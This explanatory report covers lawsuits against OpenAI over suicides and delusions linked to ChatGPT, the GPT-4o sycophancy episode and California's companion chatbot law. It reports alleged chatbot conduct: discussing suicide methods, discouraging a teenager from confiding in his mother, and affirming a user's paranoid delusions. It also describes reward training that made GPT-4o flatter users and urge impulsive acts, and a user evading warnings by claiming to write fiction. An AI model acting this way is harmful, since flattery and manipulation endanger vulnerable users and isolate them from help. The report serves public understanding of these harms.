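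In October 2025 the Raines amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened ChatGPT's instructions for these conversations. Before launching GPT-4o, the company allegedly removed a protocol that automatically ended a conversation when monitoring detected suicidal thinking or planning. It also allegedly told the model to "assume best intentions." A model with that instruction needs stronger evidence of danger before treating a question as a warning sign, so it would continue some conversations that the old protocol would have ended.

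The amended complaint alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed a safeguard, whereas the original alleged only that one was missing. If the family can prove this, they can more easily argue for punitive damages, which in California require malice, oppression or fraud rather than ordinary carelessness.

OpenAI may have had a defensible reason for such a change. Someone who has told only a chatbot about suicidal thoughts could feel abandoned if it ends the conversation, and two of the Character.AI suits describe a crisis soon after a child lost access. That would justify continuing the conversation, but not providing information about methods. OpenAI says it has trained its models since early 2023 not to provide self-harm instructions, but if the complaint quotes the conversations accurately, that training failed repeatedly.

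### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI filed its answer in late November 2025, calling Adam's death devastating but arguing that ChatGPT had not caused it. To hold OpenAI liable, a California jury would have to find that ChatGPT was a substantial factor in his death, but not necessarily the only one. The jury could also divide the fault by percentage, even under strict liability, so a defence that doesn't defeat the case might still reduce what OpenAI pays.

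OpenAI's most serious argument is that Adam had shown significant risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for several years before he used ChatGPT. If the jury concluded that he would probably have died anyway, the family would lose on causation. If it found only that he was already vulnerable, OpenAI could still be liable, because a product can be a substantial factor in the death of someone who was already unwell. The history could also help the family, because Adam described it to ChatGPT and OpenAI's systems therefore had a record of it. The jury would want to know when he did so and what changed afterwards.

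OpenAI also said that ChatGPT had directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. This helps OpenAI on fault, because it shows that the company had built a safeguard that often worked. It partly helps on the warning claim, although telling a user to seek help is different from telling him or his parents that the product may be dangerous. On causation, OpenAI could argue that he had repeated chances to get help and didn't take them. But the Raines can use the same figure, because if ChatGPT detected the danger more than 100 times, it is harder to explain why it kept discussing methods. A hotline number also does little good if other replies discourage the user from telling his mother.

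OpenAI said Adam had obtained detailed information about suicide elsewhere, including from another AI platform and a website. A jury that accepted this might decide that ChatGPT's information made no difference. It might also assign part of the fault to those other sources, which under California law would reduce OpenAI's share of the damages for the loss of Adam's companionship. The argument is strongest against the claim that ChatGPT supplied information. It is much weaker against the claim that ChatGPT drew him away from his family, because a website would not have told him that it understood him better than his brother did.

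OpenAI also cited Adam's statements that people he trusted had ignored him when he reached out to them. This could shift some of the fault to others, perhaps including his parents. The argument may also explain why the company had asked the Raines for footage of his memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised him over the previous five years. Jay Edelson, the family's lawyer, called these requests "despicable". They are harsh, but a defendant needs to identify the people it claims missed the signs. The jury would also have to weigh the allegation that ChatGPT advised Adam against confiding in his mother.

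Finally, OpenAI argued that Adam broke its terms of use, which prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm, and got around its warnings by saying that he was "building a character". If the jury agreed, it could reduce the award to reflect his share of the fault, or find that he misused the product. This argument looks like the weakest part of OpenAI's answer. Misuse usually protects a manufacturer only when it could not have foreseen the use, and OpenAI had been training its models to respond to suicidal users for two years. It could also have foreseen that a teenager would claim to be writing fiction. The terms of use are a poor defence against a 16-year-old because California generally lets minors back out of contracts.

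### Why safeguards can weaken in long conversations

On the day of the suit, OpenAI admitted in a blog post that its safeguards worked more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly recommend a hotline when a user first mentions suicide, but many messages later give an answer that its training should have prevented. OpenAI's admission has become important to the case.

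OpenAI did not explain the mechanism in detail, but part of it follows from the way a language model continues whatever text it is given. Safety training makes certain replies more likely after certain kinds of text, but it doesn't add a separate rule that is applied every time. After hundreds of messages in which the chatbot has acted as an intimate friend, a reply that fits the friendship becomes more likely and an abrupt refusal less likely. If most of the training examples are short, the model has also had little training in refusing during long conversations. A model can also take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an early mention of suicide may eventually drop out of its input.

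THE Journal's *OpenAI to Enhance ChatGPT Safety Features* (2025) notes that the safeguards are also harder to keep consistent because ChatGPT can draw on earlier conversations. It might retain details about a user's hobbies and family but not respond to signs that he was suicidal the day before. OpenAI said it was researching how to carry such warnings from one chat to the next.

OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious a message was and let through content they should have blocked. It said it was adjusting the thresholds. The Raines allege almost the opposite problem in Adam's case, which a more sensitive classifier would not fix. They say the monitoring detected the danger but no action followed.

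The admission helps the Raines with their failure-to-warn claim, because OpenAI wrote that it had learned of the problem "over time" but did not say when. If engineers knew in 2024 that long conversations weakened the safeguards, the family can ask why the company didn't tell users. That argument would be weaker if the engineers only learned this in the summer of 2025, after Adam had died.

### What OpenAI changed and when

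OpenAI published its plans for new safeguards on the day the lawsuit was filed, a response time of zero days, but it must have started work on them earlier. It wrote that it had intended to share more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" had made it important to do so sooner. *The New York Times* published a long report on Adam's death the same day, and OpenAI probably knew the story was coming, since reporters normally ask a company for comment.

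The August post also shows which of the later features OpenAI had already planned, or at least made public, when the Raines sued.

| Change to ChatGPT | Date | What OpenAI had said by 26 August 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to take a break in long sessions | Before the suit | Already in use |
| Parental controls | Announced in more detail on 2 September, launched on 29 September 2025 | Coming "soon" |
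| Alerts to parents about a teenager in distress | Launched with the parental controls | Not mentioned, but OpenAI was considering messages to a contact chosen by the user |
| Routing of sensitive chats to other models | Announced on 2 September, in use by October 2025 | Not mentioned |
| Age prediction | Planned by October 2025, introduced from January 2026 | Not mentioned, but users known to be under 18 had extra protections |
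| Safety summaries that carry warnings between chats | In use with GPT-5.5 Instant, a later default model | Research under way |

OpenAI had also made GPT-5 the default model earlier in August, and said it handled mental health emergencies better than GPT-4o. This potentially important change came before the suit, though four months after Adam's death.

In its 2 September announcement, *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone*, OpenAI said that the work "has already been underway" and gave a 120-day plan. The August post supports this claim for parental controls. But OpenAI first gave a launch date a week after the suit, when it promised the controls within a month. The suit and the publicity most likely sped up a feature that was already planned. Litigation may have influenced even a plan made before August 2025, because pressure had been building since Garcia sued Character.AI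 ten months earlier.

OpenAI has a legal reason to stress that it was already working on these features. California doesn't allow plaintiffs to use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, but its courts have allowed such evidence in strict product liability cases. A feature that looks like a reaction to Adam's death could help the Raines argue that a safer design was already possible.

The parental controls became available 34 days after the suit and 171 days after Adam died. Parents who link their account to their teenager's can limit how the teenager uses ChatGPT. They are also notified if OpenAI's system flags that the teenager may be in acute distress. These alerts come closest to addressing the allegation about monitoring, because they reach someone who can help. An alert might have mattered to Adam, who, according to the complaint, wanted someone to notice.

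These controls work only if a parent has linked the accounts, and parents who think of ChatGPT as a homework tool have little reason to do so. Charbel Habib had little reason either. His 15-year-old son Mathias, who had also started out using ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide in Lebanon in April 2026, after OpenAI had introduced the controls. "We were not worried," Habib said, according to Focal News. He alleges that his son asked the chatbot whether he should kill himself and that it neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. These are allegations about one teenager, and it would matter a great deal whether ChatGPT was treating his account as a minor's. Still, they suggest that a feature that relies on a parent's suspicion will miss some of the children it is meant to protect.

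Routing, which doesn't depend on a parent, passes a conversation to a reasoning model when the system detects signs of distress. A reasoning model works through intermediate steps before it replies, so it has more opportunity to apply its safety rules. By October 2025 OpenAI was sending sensitive conversations that began on other models to safer ones, according to its *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*. The new model still receives the same long conversation, so it faces the same pull towards agreement, though it may resist it better. Routing also fails if the classifier doesn't detect the distress. The October post also lists break reminders as an improvement, although OpenAI had described them as already working on the day the Raines sued.

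Age prediction is meant to protect teenagers whose parents have not set up parental controls. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) described a system that would estimate whether a user was under 18 and automatically move minors to a more protected version of ChatGPT. OpenAI began introducing it in January 2026, nine months after Adam's death. Like Character.AI's system, it will mistake some teenagers for adults.

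The safety summaries are short notes on warning signs from earlier chats, which help the model recognise a danger that no single message reveals. In OpenAI's own tests, the notes improved GPT-5.5 Instant's score for safe responses by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases and by 52% in cases of harm to others, but these percentages don't show how many unsafe replies remain. The company also rated the notes themselves in more than 4,000 evaluations. They averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety but only 4.34 for factual accuracy, and a mistaken note about a user's state of mind could affect later conversations.

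### What the family asked for and where the suit stands

The Raines asked for more than OpenAI has introduced. They wanted mandatory age verification, parental consent and parental controls for minors, and an automatic end to any conversation about methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). OpenAI estimates age instead of requiring everyone to prove it, makes parental controls optional, and continues conversations that trigger routing with a different model.

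OpenAI may have the better argument on that last demand, because ending a chat is risky. ChatGPT could still refuse to give any information about methods while keeping the conversation open, as OpenAI says its models should. The disagreement about age is more about whose interests come first. Strict verification would protect more minors, but hundreds of millions of adults would have to prove their age to use a general-purpose tool.

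The family's broader criticism is that OpenAI should not have released this version of ChatGPT when it did. Edelson told Fortune that the case would test whether OpenAI and Altman "rushed a dangerous version of ChatGPT to market" to win the AI race. Features added after the release cannot address that criticism, and the parental controls introduced in September 2025 came too late for the boy, who had died in April.

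At a hearing on 30 January 2026, the Raines opposed a petition to coordinate their case with the suits that followed, while OpenAI supported it. On 3 February the judge sided with OpenAI and paused all the cases until a trial judge could take over (San Francisco Superior Court, *Order Re*, 2026). During the pause, the parties still had to negotiate over evidence they had already requested, but they could not ask the court to settle those disputes.

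Coordination can save a family money, since the plaintiffs share the work of obtaining documents and questioning executives. It also made the Raines, who had sued more than two months before the Shamblins, wait for a process that now covers many other people's claims. In August 2026 Judge Ethan Schulman approved a team of lawyers to lead the plaintiffs' side of the litigation and warned them to work together without "undue disagreement or delay", according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The litigation was still under way when KQED published *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths* on 1 December 2026, more than 15 months after the Raines filed their complaint.

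## GPT-4o and the coordinated lawsuits in San Francisco

Adam Raine talked to GPT-4o, and the lawsuits filed after his parents' mostly concern the same model. OpenAI introduced it on 13 May 2024, and *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024) called it a step towards "much more natural human-computer interaction". It accepted text, audio, images and video, and it answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person.

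The Raines allege that OpenAI cut short its safety testing before release. According to the National Law Review, the plaintiffs in the coordinated cases allege more broadly that OpenAI rushed ChatGPT to market without adequately testing how its sycophancy and lack of safeguards would affect people's mental health. No jury has heard evidence on either allegation. If the families prove that OpenAI rushed the release, they will still have to connect it to a model that kept changing. By May 2025 the company had issued five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), so someone harmed that summer was using a somewhat different model from the one OpenAI had tested a year earlier.

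### How users' approval made the model more agreeable

One update went so badly that OpenAI withdrew it within days and explained in unusual detail how it had trained the model. After fine-tuning, OpenAI uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes replies to a prompt, reward signals score them, and OpenAI adjusts the model to make replies like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals measure things such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it, and OpenAI decides how much each signal counts.

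For the April 2025 update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In a hypothetical case, a user with no savings announces a plan to quit a job the next day. A candid reply scores 8 out of 10 on the main signal and 5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 6 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the candid reply scores higher overall, 7.7 to 6.3. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering reply scores higher, 7.5 to 6.5. Training makes such comparisons over many conversations, so the model can learn to flatter even if no one at the company wants it to.

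OpenAI gave much the same explanation. It believed that its changes had together weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and added that ChatGPT's memory of a user sometimes made the problem worse. OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no test that isolated the thumbs signal, so we can't tell how much of the change that signal caused. Yang and colleagues found that small open models acquire most of their sycophancy before preference alignment. That is compatible with OpenAI's explanation, because a model can learn to flatter from its fine-tuning data and then learn to do it more because users approve. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while" before the update.

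OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released the update anyway because of the users' response, and later admitted that this was a mistake.

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the model was validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed its standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. The episode lasted around five days, and no family had to sue before OpenAI acted. Conditions were unusually good for a fast response, though, because ordinary users could see the fault, many of them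 complained, and OpenAI had an older version to go back to.

The rollback did little to address the harms described in the lawsuits. Adam Raine died on 11 April, almost two weeks before the update, so the update can't have contributed to his death. Several other plaintiffs describe conversations that went on for months. OpenAI restored a version it considered more balanced, but it published no measurement of how sycophantic that version was.

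OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let bad behaviour block a launch. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That is a better target than thumbs-up ratings, but it still measures whether people like the product, and someone who has come to depend on a chatbot may be very satisfied with it.

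### Why OpenAI brought GPT-4o back

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users' old GPT-4o conversations would now open in GPT-5, according to release notes quoted by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). Many people were very unhappy. The next day Altman announced that Plus subscribers could keep using GPT-4o while the company watched how many did (Willison, 2025). By 13 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users, and SiliconANGLE (2025) quoted Altman's promise of "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

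The model then stayed in ChatGPT until 13 February 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced the date on 29 January, giving users 15 days' notice. The protests kept GPT-4o available for about six months after its first removal, but only for paying users. By October 2025, OpenAI was also giving these users some extra protection by routing sensitive conversations to other models.

OpenAI said some subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred GPT-4o's "conversational style and warmth". The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) describes some users as attached to a model known for its people-pleasing style. The quality these users wanted back is close to the one the lawsuits call a defect. OpenAI had also released the bad update in April because test users liked it.

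OpenAI had reasons to bring the model back. Most of its users were presumably adults who had come to no harm, and two of the Character.AI suits suggest that suddenly losing access could be risky for a dependent user. But the people who find it hardest to give up a chatbot may also be the ones most at risk from it, so their protests are poor evidence that it is safe. OpenAI could have restored the model with a fixed end date, which would have allowed a gradual change without making the model's availability depend on user demand.

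By January 2026 only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day, according to OpenAI, but that is still a lot of people. OpenAI had claimed more than 700 million weekly users in August 2025, and 0.1% of that is 700,000, although fewer people use ChatGPT on any one day.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o 99 days after seven lawsuits were filed together. The lawsuits may have made OpenAI keener to retire the model, but the dates alone cannot show it. In its announcement, OpenAI said that usage had fallen and that newer models now offered the warmth and customisation people had asked for. It didn't mention litigation or sycophancy. OpenAI also retires models routinely. It withdrew GPT-5.1 on 11 March 2026, and in May it announced the retirement of o3 and GPT-4.5 in its *Model Release Notes*.

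The retirement was also incomplete. Business, enterprise and education customers could use GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. After that, the model remained available through the API, which other companies use to build products on OpenAI's models.

### The seven suits of 6 November 2025

On 6 November 2025, the Social Media Victims Law Center and Tech Justice Law, the two groups that had represented Megan Garcia, filed seven suits against OpenAI and Altman in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Four are about people who died by suicide, and the other three are by people who survived. The ages and alleged harms below come from the lawyers' petition to coordinate the cases, which accompanies the San Francisco Superior Court's order.

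| Suit | Person harmed | Age | Alleged harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Shamblin* | Zane Shamblin | 23 | Death |
| *Fox* | Joe Ceccanti | 48 | Death |
| *Enneking* | Joshua Enneking | 26 or 32 (the petition gives both) | Death |
| *Lacey* | Amaurie Lacey | 17 | Death |
| *Brooks* | Allan Brooks | 48 | Delusions |
| *Irwin* | Jacob Irwin | 30 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |
| *Madden* | Hannah Madden | 32 | Delusions and suicidal thoughts |

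Amaurie Lacey was the only minor among the seven. Parental controls and age prediction, two of OpenAI's main changes after the Raines sued, would not have helped the other six. A change to the model that adults used, or to how it handled a user in distress, could have protected them.

All seven suits claim strict product liability, negligence and unfair business practices. The plaintiffs blame similar features, including ChatGPT's memory for intimate details, its humanlike manner, its sycophancy and its constant availability. The four suits over deaths also claim that OpenAI was negligent because it broke a safety law. All four cite California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, and the Shamblins also cite the law on manslaughter. The word "deliberately" will be a problem for the families. They can point to replies that seemed to encourage suicide, but OpenAI will presumably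 answer that nobody at the company intended them.

The surviving users face different problems of proof. They can testify about what they believed and when, which nobody can do for Zane Shamblin, but OpenAI's lawyers can also question them and ask for their medical records. A delusion also has no exact start date. A jury would have to decide whether ChatGPT caused a false belief, strengthened one that the user already held, or merely agreed with beliefs that an illness would have produced anyway.

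The petition blurs this distinction. It attributes "AI-related delusional disorder", which is not an established diagnosis, to all seven people and to Adam Raine, although his parents' allegations are mainly about despair and isolation. It also lists a wrongful death claim for Hannah Madden, who is alive. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, called the petition helpful but "partisan", which seems fair.

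### How twelve cases came before one judge

Eight days after filing the suits, the lawyers asked California's Judicial Council to coordinate their seven cases with the Raines'. Coordination puts similar suits from several counties before one judge. The lawyers expected to question at least 20 OpenAI employees, 15 experts and 25 other witnesses, and to go through terabytes of records. Without coordination, several judges could have supervised much of the same work and ruled differently on the same legal questions.

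Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition on 3 February 2026, creating Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding No. 5431. By then lawyers had given notice of four more suits, from San Francisco, Los Angeles, Alameda and San Diego, which brought the total to twelve. Murphy left out another suit, by Taylor Rose Knowlton, because he had no information that it had met the notice rules, but she could raise the matter with the next judge.

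Murphy's findings were procedural. He found that the cases were suitable for coordination and "complex", which in California means that they need exceptional management by a judge. He recommended San Francisco as the site and named the appeals court that would review the rulings. He did not decide whether GPT-4o was defective or had harmed anyone. He also did not decide whether ChatGPT is legally a product, although the proceeding's official title is *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*.

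Under coordination, each family keeps its own case and must still prove what happened to its own relative. The petition relied on a 1992 appeal over about 600 breast implant suits. The trial court had refused to coordinate them because the implants, manufacturers and injuries differed. The appeals court disagreed because the lawyers would prepare much of the evidence in the same way. The ChatGPT cases have more in common, since they all involve one company and one chatbot. The petition also says that all the plaintiffs used "the same version" of ChatGPT, which is doubtful because OpenAI updated GPT-4o so often.

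The procedure speeds up the litigation as a whole. The plaintiffs can share the work of gathering evidence, and one ruling on a shared legal question can cover every case. The procedure may also make a settlement easier. The petition argues that when mass litigation settles, a court has almost always gathered the cases together first, though it concedes that the chance of a settlement here is hard to assess.

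But coordination slows down whoever was furthest ahead. First County Bank, which is suing over the death of Suzanne Adams, had joined the Raines in opposing it. The law firm Edelson had filed both suits. OpenAI had also asked for a stay, or pause, and Murphy's order granted one without the hearing scheduled for 19 February.

The pause also stopped challenges to whether the complaints made valid legal claims, which is often the stage when a court would first consider whether ChatGPT is a product. In Florida, Conway reached the equivalent question seven months after Garcia sued. In San Francisco, it took about six months from Murphy's order just to get a team of lead lawyers for the plaintiffs approved.

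On 14 October 2026, Tech Justice Law and other lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits the same day. Two of the San Francisco plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of conversation with ChatGPT left them with psychosis. Hill had wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works had wanted an authoritative source of information, according to Tech Justice Law (2026). Both are recovering. By 1 December, the proceeding had grown from 12 suits to 33.

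The proceeding also now extends beyond GPT-4o, although Tech Justice Law still describes it as being about that model. Mathias Habib, whose father filed one of the October suits, died in April 2026. His alleged conversations about suicide took place in March and April, after OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. If the allegations are true, the danger continued after the model was gone.

### The Soelberg suits and the federal ruling

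First County Bank's case concerns the deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker. Soelberg killed Adams and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. According to the complaints, he had spent hundreds of hours over several months talking with GPT-4o. The chatbot allegedly told him that he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain, that enemies were trying to assassinate him, and that his mother was spying on him and had tried to kill him. It also allegedly said that his love had given it a soul.

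The deaths led to two suits. The bank, as executor of Adams's estate, sued in state court in December 2025, and its case became one of the twelve. About three weeks later, on 29 December, Emily Lyons sued in federal court in San Francisco on behalf of Soelberg's estate. Both suits claim strict liability, negligence, unfair competition and wrongful death.

Adams's estate may have the easier case. The conversations were her son Soelberg's, so OpenAI can't readily argue that she misused ChatGPT or ignored its warnings, as it argues about Adam Raine. It could still argue that the killing was Soelberg's act and that it owed her no duty. Soelberg's estate has to explain why a company should compensate the estate of a man who killed someone. OpenAI could also use his history to dispute causation, since the federal complaint mentions alcohol abuse and a 2018 divorce.

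OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss Lyons's case, or at least pause it until the state case ended. It relied on the Colorado River doctrine, named after a 1976 Supreme Court decision, which lets a federal judge in exceptional circumstances defer to a state court handling much the same dispute. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) gives his main reason as "substantial doubt" that the state case would resolve everything in the federal one.

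Seeborg pointed out that the two suits involve different questions about the same chatbot. The state case is about whether ChatGPT encouraged delusions in a way that caused Adams's death, and the federal case is about whether it did so in a way that caused Soelberg's suicide. A jury could find that it caused one death but not the other. The failure to warn claims could differ too, because OpenAI might have known that its chatbot could lead users to harm themselves without knowing that it could lead them to harm others. According to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*, he also rejected the argument that the family was shopping for a favourable court or trying to collect twice for the same events.

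Seeborg decided only that the federal case could continue alongside the state one, but headlines made the ruling sound more important. Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT* is accurate about the outcome, but a reader might think Seeborg had found some merit in the claims. Conway's ruling in *Garcia* went much further, because she considered whether the mother's allegations, if true, would amount to legal wrongs. The reports of Seeborg's order describe no decision on that question, on causation or on whether ChatGPT is a product.

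Because of the order, Lyons does not have to wait while 33 state cases move together, so a federal court could decide the main legal questions first. Its rulings might persuade Judge Ethan Schulman, who oversees those cases, but a federal judge's reading of California law doesn't bind the state's courts.

### Whether ChatGPT is a product

On 1 December 2026, Focal News still described whether ChatGPT is a product or a service as a central question in the coordinated cases. There was no known ruling on it and no known trial date.

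The National Law Review describes two approaches from social media cases that Schulman could follow. In 2023, a California state judge looked at Facebook as a whole, decided it was more like a service and dismissed a negligent design claim. That same year, a federal judge in California refused to classify social media platforms as a whole and asked whether each feature the plaintiffs challenged was a product. The feature-by-feature approach would suit the families better, because they could argue that ChatGPT's memory, for instance, is a product feature even if the court considered conversation with the chatbot a service.

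Sycophancy is harder to isolate as a feature. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers cannot say precisely why a model chooses certain words over others. While a car maker can trace a faulty brake to a design drawing, nobody at OpenAI wrote the sentences that Soelberg read, so it could be difficult to prove that a particular design choice caused a particular reply.

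OpenAI's own explanation of the April 2025 update gives the families a partial answer, because it shows that the company could trace a general tendency to flatter to training choices, even if it couldn't explain each sentence the model wrote. It also shows that OpenAI could make the model less agreeable within days, which supports the argument that a safer design was feasible. The families would still need to show that similar choices shaped the versions their relatives used, and most of the evidence for that is in OpenAI's internal records.

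## Companion chatbot laws and government enforcement

State legislatures wrote rules that apply whether or not ChatGPT counts as a product, a question the families in San Francisco were still waiting for a court to decide. The best known is California's Senate Bill 243, which Senator Steve Padilla introduced on 30 January 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, 2025), 100 days after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI.

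Garcia's suit clearly influenced the bill. Senator Padilla cited her son's death in arguing for it, and Garcia campaigned with him and testified at several hearings, according to his office. The Raines sued too late to prompt the bill but before the final votes, and Padilla wrote to every California legislator after learning of Adam's death. The Assembly passed the bill 59 to 1 on 10 September 2025, and the Senate approved the amended version 33 to 3 the next day, as LegiScan's *CA SB243* (2025) records. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 13 October. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026), 14 months after Garcia sued and 22 months after Setzer died.

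### What SB 243 requires

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) defines a companion chatbot by what it can do rather than by how its maker sells it. It covers AI systems that give human-like responses and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs", for example by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. It excludes bots that businesses use only for purposes such as customer service, video game characters that can talk only about the game, and smart speakers that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotion.

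Character.AI clearly fits this definition. ChatGPT probably does too, since it remembers users and many people confide in it. TechNet, a technology trade group, complained that the definition still included general-purpose models, and asked whether a chatbot that conducts a mock interview would be meeting someone's social needs. The wording is vague, but a narrower definition could have missed the cases that worried legislators. For example, a law limited to apps marketed as companions would not have covered ChatGPT, which Adam Raine first used for schoolwork.

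Some of the duties apply to every user. If a reasonable person would be misled into thinking the chatbot was human, the operator must disclose that it is not. The operator must also warn that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. It may offer a companion chatbot only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the operator must publish the protocol's details online.

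The law doesn't specify how well the protocol must work. ChatGPT was already referring users to crisis services, so OpenAI could argue that it had much of what California now requires. A family's lawyer could answer that a company has no real protocol "for preventing" such content if its chatbot keeps discussing methods. A court could reasonably accept either reading.

The law adds three duties when the operator knows a user is a minor. The operator must tell the minor that they are talking to AI. By default, it must remind them at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

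These duties apply only when a company "knows" that a user is a minor. A minor who gives a false age may therefore get no reminders, and a company that never checks ages has fewer duties than one that does. If OpenAI's age-prediction system estimates that a user is probably 15, the company may or may not "know" this in the sense the law intends.

From 1 July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish the data. They must describe their protocols and give the number of crisis referrals they issued in the previous year. This number will be hard to interpret because it could rise if more users are in distress, if the company detects distress better, or if the app has more users. Operators don't have to report how often their protocols failed, so the figures will not show whether the law reduced harm.

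SB 243 also gives injured people a private right of action, which lets them sue under the statute themselves. They can seek a court order, legal fees, and either their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. If each missed reminder counts as a violation, a teenager who should have received five and got none could claim $5,000 without proving a loss of that size, but would still have to show that the violation injured them. In a wrongful death suit, the $1,000 minimum would hardly matter. The law would help the family more by setting a fixed duty, so they wouldn't need to persuade a jury that a safer design was possible. They would still have to prove causation. They could also bring the usual product liability claims, because the law expressly leaves other legal duties in place.

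TechNet wanted only the attorney general to enforce the law. It argued that private suits would punish companies for trivial glitches and encourage confidential settlements. The concern about confidentiality is reasonable, since the terms of the *Garcia* settlement are not public. But if only the attorney general could enforce the law, a family's remedy would depend on that office's budget and priorities.

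### What the legislature removed

Earlier versions of the bill were considerably stronger. The biggest cuts came on 4 September 2025, nine days after the Raines sued, when publicity about chatbots and suicide was at its height. An official summary of the amended version, California Legislature's *SB 243* (2025), states that the bill lost some of its support because of the changes. The table compares the law with provisions from earlier versions, including the one described in Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 243*.

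| Subject | Earlier versions | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards for using the app | Reasonable steps to stop chatbots giving rewards at unpredictable intervals | No rule |
| Reminders every three hours | For all users | Only for users the operator knows are minors |
| Independent audits | Regular audits, with a published summary | None |
| Data on suicide | How often suicidal thoughts came up, whether from the user or the chatbot | How many crisis referrals the operator issued |

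Tech Oversight California, an advocacy group, withdrew its support three days later. In the group's letter, *SB 243 Remove Support*, Haworth (2025) objected to the new exemptions for video games and smart speakers and warned that the bill would give parents "a false sense of protection." A California paediatricians' group also withdrew its support, according to *Advocates Criticize Changes to AI Chatbot Safety Bill* (KFI AM 640, 2025). The Computer and Communications Industry Association switched from opposing the bill to supporting it (CalMatters, 2025), which suggests that the changes were more than technical.

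The rule on rewards may have been the most important provision cut from the bill. It would have stopped chatbots from giving rewards at unpredictable intervals, as gambling machines do, which encourages people to keep playing. Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 243* (2025) quotes the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, which understood the rule as also covering efforts to increase engagement. Of all the bill's provisions, this one came closest to addressing the kind of training that Chai described in 2023. The law as signed does not directly restrict what a company trains its chatbot to achieve.

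However, legislators had a legal reason to be careful. The Electronic Frontier Foundation argued that the rule on rewards restricted speech, so the state would need a compelling reason for it and would have to draft it narrowly. Judge Conway had left open whether a chatbot's output is speech, and courts had already blocked two other California laws on children's use of the internet. This may explain why legislators dropped the rule. It explains less well why they dropped the audits, which would have checked whether companies were complying.

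### The stricter bill that Newsom vetoed

On the day he signed SB 243, Newsom vetoed Assembly Bill 1064, which Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan had introduced on 20 February 2025. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would have banned companies from offering companion chatbots to children unless the chatbots were "not foreseeably capable" of certain conduct, including encouraging self-harm and engaging in sexual exchanges. It would have required companies to achieve that result rather than to have a procedure, as SB 243 does.

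Newsom wrote that the restrictions were so broad that they might "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products, as Newsday (2025) reported. His concern was reasonable, because a company can make a harmful reply very unlikely but can hardly guarantee that no child will ever get one. A strict judge could have decided that any language model was foreseeably capable of harm. *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025), from Common Sense Media, which had sponsored the bill, blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign" by technology companies, but the lobbying doesn't show that Newsom's objection was insincere.

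Sixteen days after the veto, Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for minors, accepting for its own app the kind of restriction Newsom had worried about. This is some evidence that a ban on companion apps is workable, but weaker evidence about ChatGPT, which many teenagers use mainly for homework.

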